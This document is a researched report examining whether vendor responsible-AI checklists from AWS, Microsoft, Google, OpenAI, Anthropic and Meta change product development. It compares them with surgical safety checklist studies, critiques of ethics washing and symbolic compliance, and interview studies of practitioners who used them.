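# Do vendor-issued responsible AI checklists change how companies build AI products?

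## What vendor checklists are and what it would mean for one to work

A responsible AI checklist is a list of questions, steps or requirements meant to make products that use artificial intelligence safer, fairer or more reliable. Governments, standards bodies and universities write some of them. Vendor checklists come from companies that sell or release AI models, or that sell cloud services for running them. Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publish at least one, under names such as "lens", "guide", "policy" and "standard". Their readers are practitioners, meaning anyone who works on an AI product, such as engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and compliance officers. Some work for the vendor, but many more work for its customers, who build their own products on the vendor's models or cloud.

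Checklists followed an earlier wave of ethical principles, which organisations announced and then, according to Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* project page, largely left to practitioners to put into practice. The project's researchers were encouraged by aviation, medicine and structural engineering, where checklists have saved lives, but warned that practitioners may misuse or ignore a checklist that does not fit their needs. The analogy is also weak because an instruction to consider potential harms to different groups has no visible end state, unlike a co-pilot's check that the flaps are set. Two teams can both tick the item after doing very different amounts of work.

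### Advice, contract terms and internal rules

How much a vendor's document affects the way companies build products depends partly on what happens to those that ignore it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page for developers, recommends that a human review outputs before they are used wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields and when the output is code. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes nearly the same step a condition of using its model, Claude, for certain purposes. When Claude produces a recommendation about someone's medical treatment, credit, job application or tenancy, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it, and the individual must be told that AI played a part. Customers who break the policy risk losing access.

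A vendor's rules for its own staff have authority because the vendor employs them. The main public example is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which helps define product development requirements, according to Microsoft's *Principles and approach* page. The second version of the Standard uses the imperative throughout. For instance, Microsoft instructs its teams to define and document release criteria, along with the performance measures and error types those criteria apply to. Customers can read and copy the Standard, but it does not bind them.

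Vendors issue advice to customers, terms that customers must accept, and rules for their own employees, and one vendor may issue more than one kind. Meta "recommends" that developers follow its guide to building responsibly (the document behind its *Responsible Use Guide* page), but anyone who uses its Llama 3 model agrees to the model's *Acceptable Use Policy* by doing so. A vendor's terms can also give developers a reason to follow its advice. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to their requests. According to its *Safety checks* page, this lets OpenAI block one abusive user without affecting the rest of the organisation's access, which a company might want even if it had no interest in responsible AI.

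### What the documents contain

AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) is an elaborate supplement, or "lens" in AWS's terms, to the company's Well-Architected Framework, which gives guidance on designing cloud systems. The version online in late 2026 is still dated 19 November 2025. AWS's launch post lists eight focus areas: describing the use case, assessing benefits and risks, defining release criteria, designing datasets, designing the system, deciding on release from evidence, guiding downstream users, and monitoring the product until its retirement. Each area contains questions with best practices for each. One question, in AWS's *Address unmet release criteria*, is "How will you address release criteria that are not met?" A typical best practice, AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, has a team identify where one goal works against another (strict privacy may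 make a model harder to explain), set a limit for each, and record the final thresholds and the reasons for them. The lens covers only narrow applications, and AWS's *Use case* page excludes general-purpose systems, such as one that will chat with anyone about anything.

AWS tells readers to treat the items as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements" and leaves builders to decide which ones apply. It adds: "Do not use this guidance as a compliance or assurance checklist." That warning is mainly about law, and AWS goes on to explain that every organisation must work out for itself how to meet the regulations and standards that apply to it. Still, a compliance officer could understandably take the material for a checklist. AWS rates the risk of leaving out the best practice on trade-offs as "High", though it means a risk to the reader's project or business, not a legal one. That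 best practice also cites two clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and suggests keeping records for "future reference and auditing". AWS's *Architecting for AI excellence* (2025), another launch post, presents the lens as a way to track systems against best practices and find gaps, and teams can load the lens into AWS's own review tool.

Microsoft's fairness checklist is older and covers a narrower subject in more depth. Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, which accompanies a 2020 research paper, has six stages: Envision, Define, Prototype, Build, Launch and Evolve. Each stage lists regular meetings where a team might discuss the items, such as design reviews, go/no-go discussions and the review before launch. Some early items cover whether the system should exist at all and who will gain or lose power because of it. A later item calls for user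 tests with results broken down by group, even when the system already meets its fairness criteria, because those criteria may have missed something. Although Microsoft issued the checklist, it has none of the Standard's authority. Madaio and colleagues offer it as a starting point for teams to customise and state that completing it will not guarantee fairness.

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group wrote the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) for product managers and user experience designers. Its six chapters follow the course of product development, and it comes with a worksheet for each chapter and a workshop kit. Google's tutorial *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* lists seven guiding questions, including "When and how should I use AI in my product?" and "How do I support users when something goes wrong?" These questions concern good design as much as ethics. The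 latest revision Google lists is from 18 May 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT, so a team building an AI agent in late 2026 would be using advice written for an earlier kind of product.

Guidance from the model providers is more recent and closer to engineering. OpenAI's page has sample code that calls GPT-5.6, and a programmer can do most of its items in an afternoon or a week: running outputs through a free moderation service, attacking one's own application to see whether it breaks ("red-teaming"), requiring users to log in, limiting the length of what they can type, and giving them a way to report problems and having a person read the reports. Meta's guide, revised for its Llama 4 models, starts at an earlier stage, with deciding the intended use and audience and then writing a content policy that defines what the product may produce (*Developer use guide resources*). In August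 2026 Meta still listed the guide on its developer site beside its newer Muse models. Anthropic's terms are the most recent of these documents. The current version, announced in October in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026, with clearer requirements for high-risk uses and new controls for cases in which Claude operates physical equipment.

Checklists often refer to other instruments. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that states the model's intended uses, its limits and the tests its makers ran. Madaio and colleagues suggest writing one at the prototype stage, and AWS's *Responsible AI* page offers similar documents for Amazon's own services, called AI Service Cards. An impact assessment is a written account, made before release, of whom a system may affect and how. A Microsoft planning template illustrates the form with a table that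 has a row for each group of people and columns for the potential impact, how it would come about, how serious the risk is and whether the group is vulnerable. A fairness toolkit is software that measures or reduces differences in a model's results between groups. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, looks for such differences in the data, in the trained model and in the model once in use.

### The condominium listing

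AWS introduces its lens with the example of an application that uses private and public data to write descriptions of condominiums for sale. It asks whether the text is equally welcoming to every demographic group of buyers, whether the features it mentions match the data or include some the model invented, and whether it reveals private details about owners or past occupants. It also asks whether the uploaded photographs are free of unsafe content and whether generated images are accurate and watermarked.

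Suppose that a small team at a property website builds this application and works through the lens. The details here are invented but ordinary. If the questions have an effect, the team decides early on that it will release the application only if at most 1% of descriptions mention a feature the flat lacks. It runs the application on 500 past listings whose facts an agent has confirmed and finds invented features in 20 of them, or 4%, mostly parking spaces and balconies where the database had a blank. The engineers change the program so that it draws only on completed fields, and a second run produces three errors. To test whether the descriptions welcome all buyers equally, they generate descriptions of one flat under a dozen different addresses. The model recommends it to "young professionals" in one district and to "growing families" in another, so they stop it from describing buyers at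 all. They also remove owners' names from the records before sending them to the model. They cannot get the generated images to an acceptable standard, so the site launches with photographs only.

Another team could answer the same questions in an hour. Under fairness, it writes that the prompt tells the model to use inclusive language; under accuracy, that agents can correct a listing before it goes live; and under privacy, that all the sources are public or licensed. These statements may all be true, but they describe what was already in place when the team opened the document.

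That team was careless, but a conscientious team can also leave its product unchanged. Suppose its error rate is 4% and its limit is 1%. In the item on trade-offs, AWS invites teams to reconsider their thresholds in light of their priorities and to document the decision. The team could raise the limit to 5% and record that stricter filtering made the descriptions dull. For criteria that remain unmet, AWS's guidance includes documenting the limitations and reviewing whether business objectives still support the release. Madaio and colleagues' checklist includes sixteen similar items, spread over all six stages, under which the team should revise the system or the plans for it or, if this is not possible, document why and consider stopping or rolling back. Such clauses are reasonable, because engineers cannot remove every harm and a written reason gives a later reviewer something to challenge.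 But they also allow a team to keep a complete and honest record without altering the product. To find out whether the product changed, someone has to look at the test results, the code or the listings themselves.

Binding terms would only partly cover this application. If the team built it on Claude, Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices would apply, and a chat feature for buyers would have to disclose that it was an AI. The stricter rules on human review would probably not apply, because a description of a flat does not decide anything about a person. Under housing, Anthropic lists decisions such as approving or ranking a rental or purchase application, and it exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. The policy does not tell the team to count invented balconies. The lens covers that problem directly, but no one has to follow it.

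### Five levels of effect

A checklist might therefore "work" by changing what practitioners know, whether they use the document, how they develop the product, the product itself, or what happens to the people it affects. The table lists these effects from weakest to strongest, with one sign of each that an observer could look for at the property website.

| Level of effect | Observable sign |
|---|---|
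| Awareness | Asked in an interview, the engineers can name the lens and describe roughly what it covers |
| Use of the document | The company's files hold a completed review of the listing application, dated before launch |
| Development process | The team runs a test for invented features before each release, which it did not do before |
| Product | The share of published descriptions with invented features falls from one version to the next |
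| Harm to people | Fewer buyers travel to see, or pay for, a flat that lacks what the listing promised |

This report asks whether checklists change companies' development processes and the AI products that result. Awareness and use of checklists matter mainly as steps toward those changes, and the changes matter because AI products can cause harm.

Evidence that a checklist succeeded at one level does not show that it succeeded at the next, because each step can fail. An engineer who knows about the lens may never open it. A team may complete the review in the week before launch, when the design is already fixed. A new test may be too easy to fail, or the team may move the threshold when the product fails it. The product may improve in a way that does not reduce harm, because the harm comes from elsewhere, such as the system that chooses which buyers see which listings. If, for illustration,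 each of these four steps succeeded half the time, only one in sixteen of the teams that knew about a checklist would do less harm because of it. A survey could therefore find that most practitioners have heard of a document even if it has almost no effect on the public.

A drop in invented features would not show that the lens worked, either. The vendor might have released a better model that month, a buyer might have sued, or a new engineer might have disliked sloppy listings. To credit the lens, one would need some idea of what the same team would have done without it, based on a comparable team that never saw it or at least a record of what changed and when. Harm is the hardest level to observe, because a buyer put off by a description does not call, and the company never learns of the harm.

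## Theoretical reasons to expect change or empty compliance

The case for checklists is that they might affect the people who use them in four ways. Each depends on conditions that a company may or may not provide.

The simplest reason to expect change is that a checklist reminds teams of steps they might forget. A team may know that it should test its condominium descriptions with different addresses and still forget in the rush before launch. This assumes that the team knows how to run the test, would run it if reminded, and can tell when it has finished. A reminder does little for a team that skipped the test because it had no time or did not want to know the result.

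A checklist can also start a discussion, which helps if some participants know things the others do not and the design can still change. Five engineers with similar backgrounds could discuss every item about affected groups without learning anything.

A checklist can also make it easier for employees to object. An engineer two months into the job may hesitate to tell a product manager that the generated images are not good enough. If the checklist requires her to report on them, she can say so without seeming confrontational. But someone who hears her must be able to act. A release review is meant to ensure this by requiring a product to pass a check before launch and giving someone the power to delay or refuse the launch.

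Finally, a blank box shows a manager or auditor that nobody did the work, provided that someone reads the form and people fill it in honestly. The chance that someone will notice a blank also gives people a reason to fill it in whether or not they did the work. Practitioners who expect a regulator or a court to read the form have reason to leave out their doubts, so wanting a good record can make the discussion less candid.

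### What surgery does and does not show

Advocates of checklists often borrow from surgery, where researchers can count deaths. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) list in eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. Staff go through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items check facts, such as whether the device that measures blood oxygen is on the patient and working. Others require people to talk to each other, with everyone giving their name and role and the surgeon going over the critical steps and expected blood loss.

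The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff carried out all six tracked safety measures for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals had to change where staff gave them.

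Better recall seems to explain this result, but it fits the figures for individual hospitals less well. At one site, staff carried out all six measures for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have caused the drop, but the researchers could not measure how faithfully teams held them. Chance could also explain part of it, as could the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to perform better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not change the results, but they accepted that they could not fully separate the Hawthorne effect from the checklist's effect.

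A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures from a three-month period before adoption with 106,370 from a three-month period after it at 101 hospitals, leaving out the months closest to the change. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. The province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

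Researchers still disagree about why the results differ. One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without holding the conversations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website in his field, that this is "what happens when you just say, 'Hey, everybody put this in.'" The eight pilot hospitals each had a local leader, support from management, training, a visit from the lead investigators and information about their own weak points. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special intervention or educational programme.

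There is good evidence that records can differ from conduct in this way. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations, according to a study that Urbach and colleagues cite. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian surgical team whose reported use of the checklist differed from what researchers observed.

Another explanation is that the checklist never had so large an effect. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a reply to their critics, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) pointed out that North American hospitals had required many of the items for years, which left fewer omissions to catch. The 2009 figures give this some support, since deaths in the four hospitals in high-income countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues also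 argued that staff tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so patients with completed lists would do better even if the list had no effect. This is a serious problem for the Dutch study, which found far fewer deaths among patients with complete checklists, but less so for Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled patients consecutively rather than selecting those with completed lists.

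Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the 2009 study, objected that the Ontario researchers had studied too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough, and that three months was too short (reported in Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*). The statistics partly support him. The Ontario study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths.

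The two camps debated again in 2019, in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande cited South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. They contrasted this with England, where an early mandate without such support led to very high rates of documentation but patchy use. Urbach and Dimick answered that South Carolina as a whole saw no change, and that hospitals able to finish a long programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande did not dispute that such studies may select teams that were ready to improve, but argued that even those teams need tools.

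A systematic review of 300 studies, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, found that only 38% gave any description of how staff completed the checklist. Those that did showed a clearer benefit for staff than for patients. The lesson for AI vendors is therefore narrower than the surgical analogy suggests. A checklist may help a willing team that also gets training and leadership, but mandatory compliance reporting can produce near-perfect reports with little sign of better results.

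Conditions are less favourable for a checklist in an AI team than they were in most of the Ontario hospitals. A surgical team works together on one patient for a few hours, whereas the people who choose the data, write the prompts and approve the launch of an AI product may never meet. A customer who downloads a lens from a website also gets no coach.

### Why critics expect little change

Some critics expect vendor documents to fail because they think the companies do not intend them to work. Ethics washing means talking about ethics to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing conduct. Wagner made this argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). Voluntary rules constrain a company less than binding ones, because the company can write them itself and nobody can take it to court for breaking them. A visible ethics programme may also persuade legislators that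 they need not act. A company that dislikes regulation therefore has a reason to publish ethical commitments whether or not it intends to keep them. Wagner did not reject every such programme, but he wanted safeguards such as outside participation and independent oversight.

The argument concerns motives, which do not directly determine effects. An engineer can learn something from a checklist even if the vendor published it to improve its image. Still, the argument fits vendors' advice to customers rather well, since the vendor gets credit for publishing the advice and suffers little of the harm if customers ignore it.

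Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argued that ethical guidelines can fail even when companies adopt them sincerely. He compared 21 sets of guidelines and concluded that they usually have no effect on decisions. Breaking a guideline leads at worst to some loss of reputation or of membership in a professional body. Companies compete on speed and profit, and their engineers have neither the training nor the standing to raise concerns. If a principle gets in the way of a launch, the company is likely to launch anyway. Hagendorff also cited an experiment in which a professional code of ethics made no difference to developers' choices.

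His argument has exceptions, and he noted some of them himself. Google withdrew from Maven, a US military project, after employees protested, although fear for its reputation may have played a part. The guidelines he studied were mostly broad principles. He thought more technical instructions would help and praised a proposal for datasheets, standard forms that record where a dataset came from and what it contains. A checklist with definite tests partly addresses his complaint, but not the lack of penalties.

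Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Doctors share the goal of restoring health, have a long tradition of professional ethics and can lose their licences, as Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) put it in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*. Software developers work to market demand and need no licence. Mittelstadt added that AI lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice. Checklists are supposed to fill that gap, but this may be hard. Surgeons in Ontario had the shared goal, the tradition and the licences, yet researchers found no clear gain from the surgical checklist.

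*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examines how technology companies handle ethics. To get anything done, the person in charge of ethics has to work through the company's own tools, such as metrics, review meetings and a business case. Concerns that fit these tools survive, but others lose their force or disappear, even if everyone involved is sincere. Hagendorff's comparison offers some support. Accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in nearly 80% of the guidelines, and he noted that the most common topics were those for which engineers already had, or could build, technical fixes. The team at the property website could easily adopt a measure of invented balconies, but would find it harder to address whether a machine should be writing these descriptions at all.

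### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, rather than because they help with the work. A school or hospital without the expected offices and policies looks negligent and may lose funds or public trust. But the policies often get in the way of daily work. Managers can meet outside expectations and still get the work done by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy separate from what staff do. This arrangement lasts as long as nobody inspects the work too closely, so organisations tend to assume that their employees are acting in good faith.

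Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) extended this line of thought to law. She studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Many responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules, visible signs of effort that managers could shape to suit the business. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues argued that judges came to treat such structures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Meeting a rule with visible structures and documents that do not serve its purpose is called symbolic compliance. Scholars have since looked for it in corporate privacy programmes.

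Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures are what one would expect under decoupling, but also if staff used the checklist faithfully and it did not help much. Someone would have to be in the operating room to tell which happened.

### Replies to the critics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Bietti accepts that companies misuse ethics but warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing moral philosophy and all ethics work as public relations, which she calls "ethics bashing". She argues that moral reasoning has value as a practice, including for people who want to criticise companies or argue for better laws, and that its misuse does not remove this value. The point is sound, but it supports checklists only to the extent that people reason when they fill them in, so it gives no grounds for trusting a form that a team completes in an hour.

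Another reply, which Edelman herself allowed for, is that an empty structure may not stay empty. The staff of an equal-opportunity office may come to believe in its purpose and press for it inside the company, and employees may hold managers to promises made only for show. Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school where accountability policies had existed largely on paper. When a new principal began to enforce them, the teachers' work changed, with a great deal of turmoil. On this view, it matters whether anyone has the job of enforcing a checklist, and a study carried out in the first year could miss the effect.

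In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the assumption behind most of this debate that principles exist first and companies then carry them out or fail to. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Nearly all could be expected to care about the victims, yet they disagreed about what that required. The developer of a support chatbot worried that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the product had a quick-exit button, sessions that reset after two hours and no accounts. An investigator held that exploiters "have no right to privacy" and favoured collecting and linking as much data as possible.

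Do-Ngoc and Carmel found four points at which a concern can go unresolved. People may not notice it, may judge that something else matters more, may lack the means to act or pass the responsibility to others, or may build only part of a remedy. One interviewee thought a forced-labour tool needed long contact with its users but had neither the money nor the mandate to arrange it. A checklist might have helped someone who had not noticed the problem, but this interviewee had.

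Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study does not strengthen the case for checklists. They suggest that a checklist alone may be too rigid for judgements that people form as they work, and they describe more points at which a good intention can fail. Their evidence is also limited to what interviewees said about their own work in one unusual field. But the study does show that effects can be hard to measure, because an outsider can't detect some decisions from the finished product. One team, for example, decided not to collect workers' photographs because of the risk of harm.

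### Do voluntary codes displace law?

Wagner and Hagendorff both suggest that voluntary codes help companies avoid binding rules. A recent American agreement offers a partial test. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on internal controls over the companies' models and on independent audits, with a board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

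Duball describes the Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which is roughly what the critics would predict. The order of events fits their argument less well, because Trump already opposed such legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Neither reason involves a voluntary code. Meanwhile, state legislatures continued to write narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

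The episode shows that a politician who does not want a law can offer a voluntary code instead. It is not clear evidence that the code displaced a law, as it would be if a bill had had the votes to pass until the companies signed. Whether the signatories change their conduct is a separate question. The Commitment covers developers of the most advanced models, so it offers little evidence about customers who build on those models.

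### What each account predicts

Most of the critical accounts predict that companies will complete the forms but change their products little, so that result alone would not show which account is right. The table therefore lists more specific signs.

| Account | What an observer should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists work as aids | Teams with the list run tests that similar teams without it leave out | Both groups run the same tests and release the same defects |
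| Checklists work only with support | Products improve where staff have training, time and a release review | Publishing the list alone does as much good |
| Ethics washing | Documents appear when regulation threatens, and the company resists outside inspection | The company pays for costly safeguards that it does not publicise |
| Weak enforcement | Teams follow cheap items and skip those that would delay a launch | Teams delay launches over an item that carries no penalty |
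| Absorption into corporate routine | Items with a metric or a business case survive, and doubts about the product itself fade | A company drops a profitable product because of such doubts |
| Decoupling | Forms are complete, and nobody compares them with the product | Managers routinely check the answers against test results |
| Symbolic compliance | Regulators or courts accept the documents as proof | Regulators test the product and disregard the documents |
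| Situated judgement (Do-Ngoc and Carmel) | The same list has different results depending on users' profession and authority | Results hardly vary between roles and organisations |

A new penalty would help distinguish two of these accounts. If Hagendorff is right that ethics fails because it isn't enforced, products should improve once companies face penalties. If Edelman is right, a vague rule with a penalty will mostly lead companies to produce more documents, unless the regulator examines the products. Ethics washing and decoupling are harder to tell apart from outside, because they differ mainly in what managers believe. Internal emails might show whether executives treat the checklist as publicity or sincerely think it works but have never checked.

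Dates can also help show whether the checklist led to a change. If the property website's engineers restricted the program to completed database fields a week after the review meeting, the checklist may have contributed, but not if they made that change a month before anyone opened the lens.

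## Interviews with people who used checklists, guides and toolkits

Practitioners helped write Microsoft's fairness checklist as part of a study. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues recruited 48 people who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects at 12 technology companies. The researchers first interviewed 14 of them about how their teams found and fixed unfairness, and showed them a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers drafted an AI checklist with colleagues. Over two rounds of workshops, 38 participants commented on the draft with sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark which items their teams would find easy or hard. In the second round, they also discussed storyboards of how a team might adopt the checklist and drew their own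 storyboards.

Most of the fairness work that participants described was improvised. Someone might happen to notice a problem and agree on a fix with nearby colleagues. People who raised concerns often risked their standing. One participant felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. "I get paid to go fast," said an engineer whose competitors released new versions every week.

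Participants hoped that a checklist would make it easier to object. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets anyone stop a release, and one asked how to offer such a button without making the person who presses it look like a troublemaker. Participants also wanted their teams to set aside time for fairness work. According to one product manager, even a team whose members all cared about fairness would drop this work when they got busy, because it was not part of the official process.

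Participants mainly feared that teams would do the minimum and conclude that their product was fair. One recalled that people had completed security checklists and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. Another expected teams to game any item with a numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore chose verbs such as "scrutinize" and set no thresholds, leaving each team to define its own fairness criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game but leaves its items without a clear end point.

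The participants insisted that the checklist had to fit their existing workflows because new steps compete with product work. Most could name moments in each stage of development when their team already paused, and an item discussed at one of those moments needs no extra meeting. The checklist is therefore organized by stage of development, whereas many others are organized by principle. Asking affected groups for their views and monitoring fairness after launch still looked hard to fit in. Teams already tracked revenue, speed and adoption after launch, but not fairness. The researchers kept items on both, hoping to push companies to change.

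Incentives were a harder problem because managers judged teams by a few business metrics, and fairness work improved none of them. One product manager suggested that a vice president review a red, yellow or green fairness rating for every product manager in the division each quarter. This would give product managers a reason to do fairness work, but other participants feared that people would game the ratings, and the study does not resolve this conflict.

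The most encouraging account was about accessibility, the practice of making software usable by people with disabilities. A product manager said that teams at first would not delay a release over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". This is one person's recollection, and it is about accessibility rather than responsible AI. Still, it describes a change in what a company was willing to release, and it involved both a checklist and the power to stop a launch.

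None of this shows that the fairness checklist worked. Participants were still helping to write it, so the study reports what they expected from it rather than how they used it. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research and the fourth had been an intern there, so participants were giving their opinions to the people who had drafted the checklist. Even so, participants were fairly blunt about its risks.

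### Adapting the checklist to a product

In a later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work. Three had already used it, and a fourth had used Deon, a data ethics checklist from the company DrivenData. Two more had used checklists only for sales or system design, and the other seven had used none. In interviews of about an hour, participants described a recent project, changed the checklist while thinking aloud, and sketched how their team had adapted or would adapt it.

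A participant who advised on policy and risk loved the early question about who will gain or lose power, but expected colleagues to reply, "What's something actionable?" Someone would have to turn the question into a task, assign it, set a deadline and decide what would count as finishing it.

The study does not include a full rewrite of this item, so the following example, for the property website, is invented. The product manager notices that agents will be able to publish descriptions that the flats' owners have never seen, which takes some control away from the owners. She rewrites the item as "Send each owner the description 24 hours before publication and correct any errors they report." A developer builds the notice, and the team agrees not to launch without it. The original item contains nothing about owners or corrections, so the team supplied nearly all the useful content. A less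 interested manager could have rewritten it as "Discuss power in the planning document."

The Deon user, who managed data scientists at a consultancy, said the team started from the standard checklist and added concerns specific to health care, such as not sharing patient information protected by HIPAA, a US law. The team discussed the checklist at a half-day meeting at the start of a project, or in a separate meeting. One question was whether to include race or gender in a model. A team needs this data to measure whether a model affects groups differently, although leaving it out may seem fairer. Once the team had settled the question, it could refer back to its decision when the question came up again. This is the study's clearest account of a checklist changing the development process, though it comes from one manager and concerns Deon rather than Microsoft's document.

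Other participants were unsure who should do this work. Most expected product managers to adapt the checklist with help from data scientists, and far fewer mentioned outside experts. A cloud architect called the task a "gray zone" with no clear owner. Participants were also unsure who could declare an item complete. A product manager who had used the checklist wanted a trained adviser to read the answers, point out what the team had missed and withhold approval if necessary. When a checklist has no thresholds, a person has to judge whether an item is complete, and most participants said their organisations had nobody with enough expertise.

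As a workaround, the policy adviser preferred to add fairness questions to the privacy review, because colleagues were tired of reviews and already had to complete that one. Teams might then consider fairness only where it overlaps with privacy. Other interviewees wanted to put the checklist items into their project-management software. Madaio and colleagues note that such software often suits tasks that a team finishes once, but a team may need to revisit fairness questions throughout a product's life.

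Some participants saw learning as the main benefit. The cloud architect thought that professionals would stay aware of the issues after completing a template a few times. If so, a checklist could be useful even when nobody reads the completed form. But the study's evidence for this is what participants believed about their colleagues, and one participant warned that the checklist helps only people who engage with it in good faith.

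### Google's guidebook in use

For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which had been available for several years. The participants came from 23 teams at 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google. Nearly all were designers, user researchers or product managers, because the researchers could not recruit any engineers or data scientists. Participants described a recent case of using the guidebook, and some shared the worksheets and slides they had made.

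Participants often used the guidebook to teach and persuade colleagues, although the researchers had mainly expected to hear about product design. One participant gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Eleven of the 23 teams wrote their own guidelines using the guidebook as a reference. User researchers cited it to data scientists who doubted that a few interviews could support a general recommendation.

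Some teams also changed how they worked. A designer of a medical diagnosis product asked colleagues to fill in a worksheet separately, stating who the product was for, what it was for and how it would help. Their answers differed, so the team had to discuss what it was building. Checklists are supposed to start discussions like this, and the worksheet did so because the colleagues wrote their answers before hearing each other's.

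Participants also reported effects on products. A design manager said the team had followed the guidebook in giving users more explanations and control. When a user researcher wanted to add explanations, colleagues resisted and asked whether these belonged in the first release. The design team made its case by testing mock-ups with users. The guidebook may have suggested the idea, but the team also needed evidence about its own product.

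Other participants found problems too late or had no power to act on them. Most discovered problems during testing or after launch, when changes cost more. One team released image-recognition features without good ways for users to give feedback and improved them only after seeing the effects. Another participant rarely got to ask the guidebook's opening question, whether a product should use machine learning at all, because that had already been decided when the work was assigned.

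Participants used the chapter on data collection least, mostly because they worked with models that someone else had trained. Of the 20 participants who were not managers, only three had helped to collect the initial training data. Much of a vendor's advice about datasets may therefore reach people who have no dataset to change.

Participants generally thought that the guidebook had improved their products, but several did not know how to measure the improvement. They mostly mentioned gains in adoption, satisfaction, engagement and the speed or success with which users completed tasks, which do not show that the products caused less harm. Yildirim and colleagues did not set out to test whether the guidebook improves products. They recruited only people who had used it, which excluded anyone who had opened it once and closed it, and they acknowledged that their participants may be unusually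 motivated.

Google had a stake in the results. The team behind the guidebook ran the study, and two of the five authors had helped develop the guidebook, though they did not do the interviews. Google's legal department helped review the manuscript and decide whether to submit it. The paper includes plenty of criticism, such as complaints that the guidebook gives little help with choosing a problem. But an outsider cannot know whether Google would have published a finding that the guidebook made no difference.

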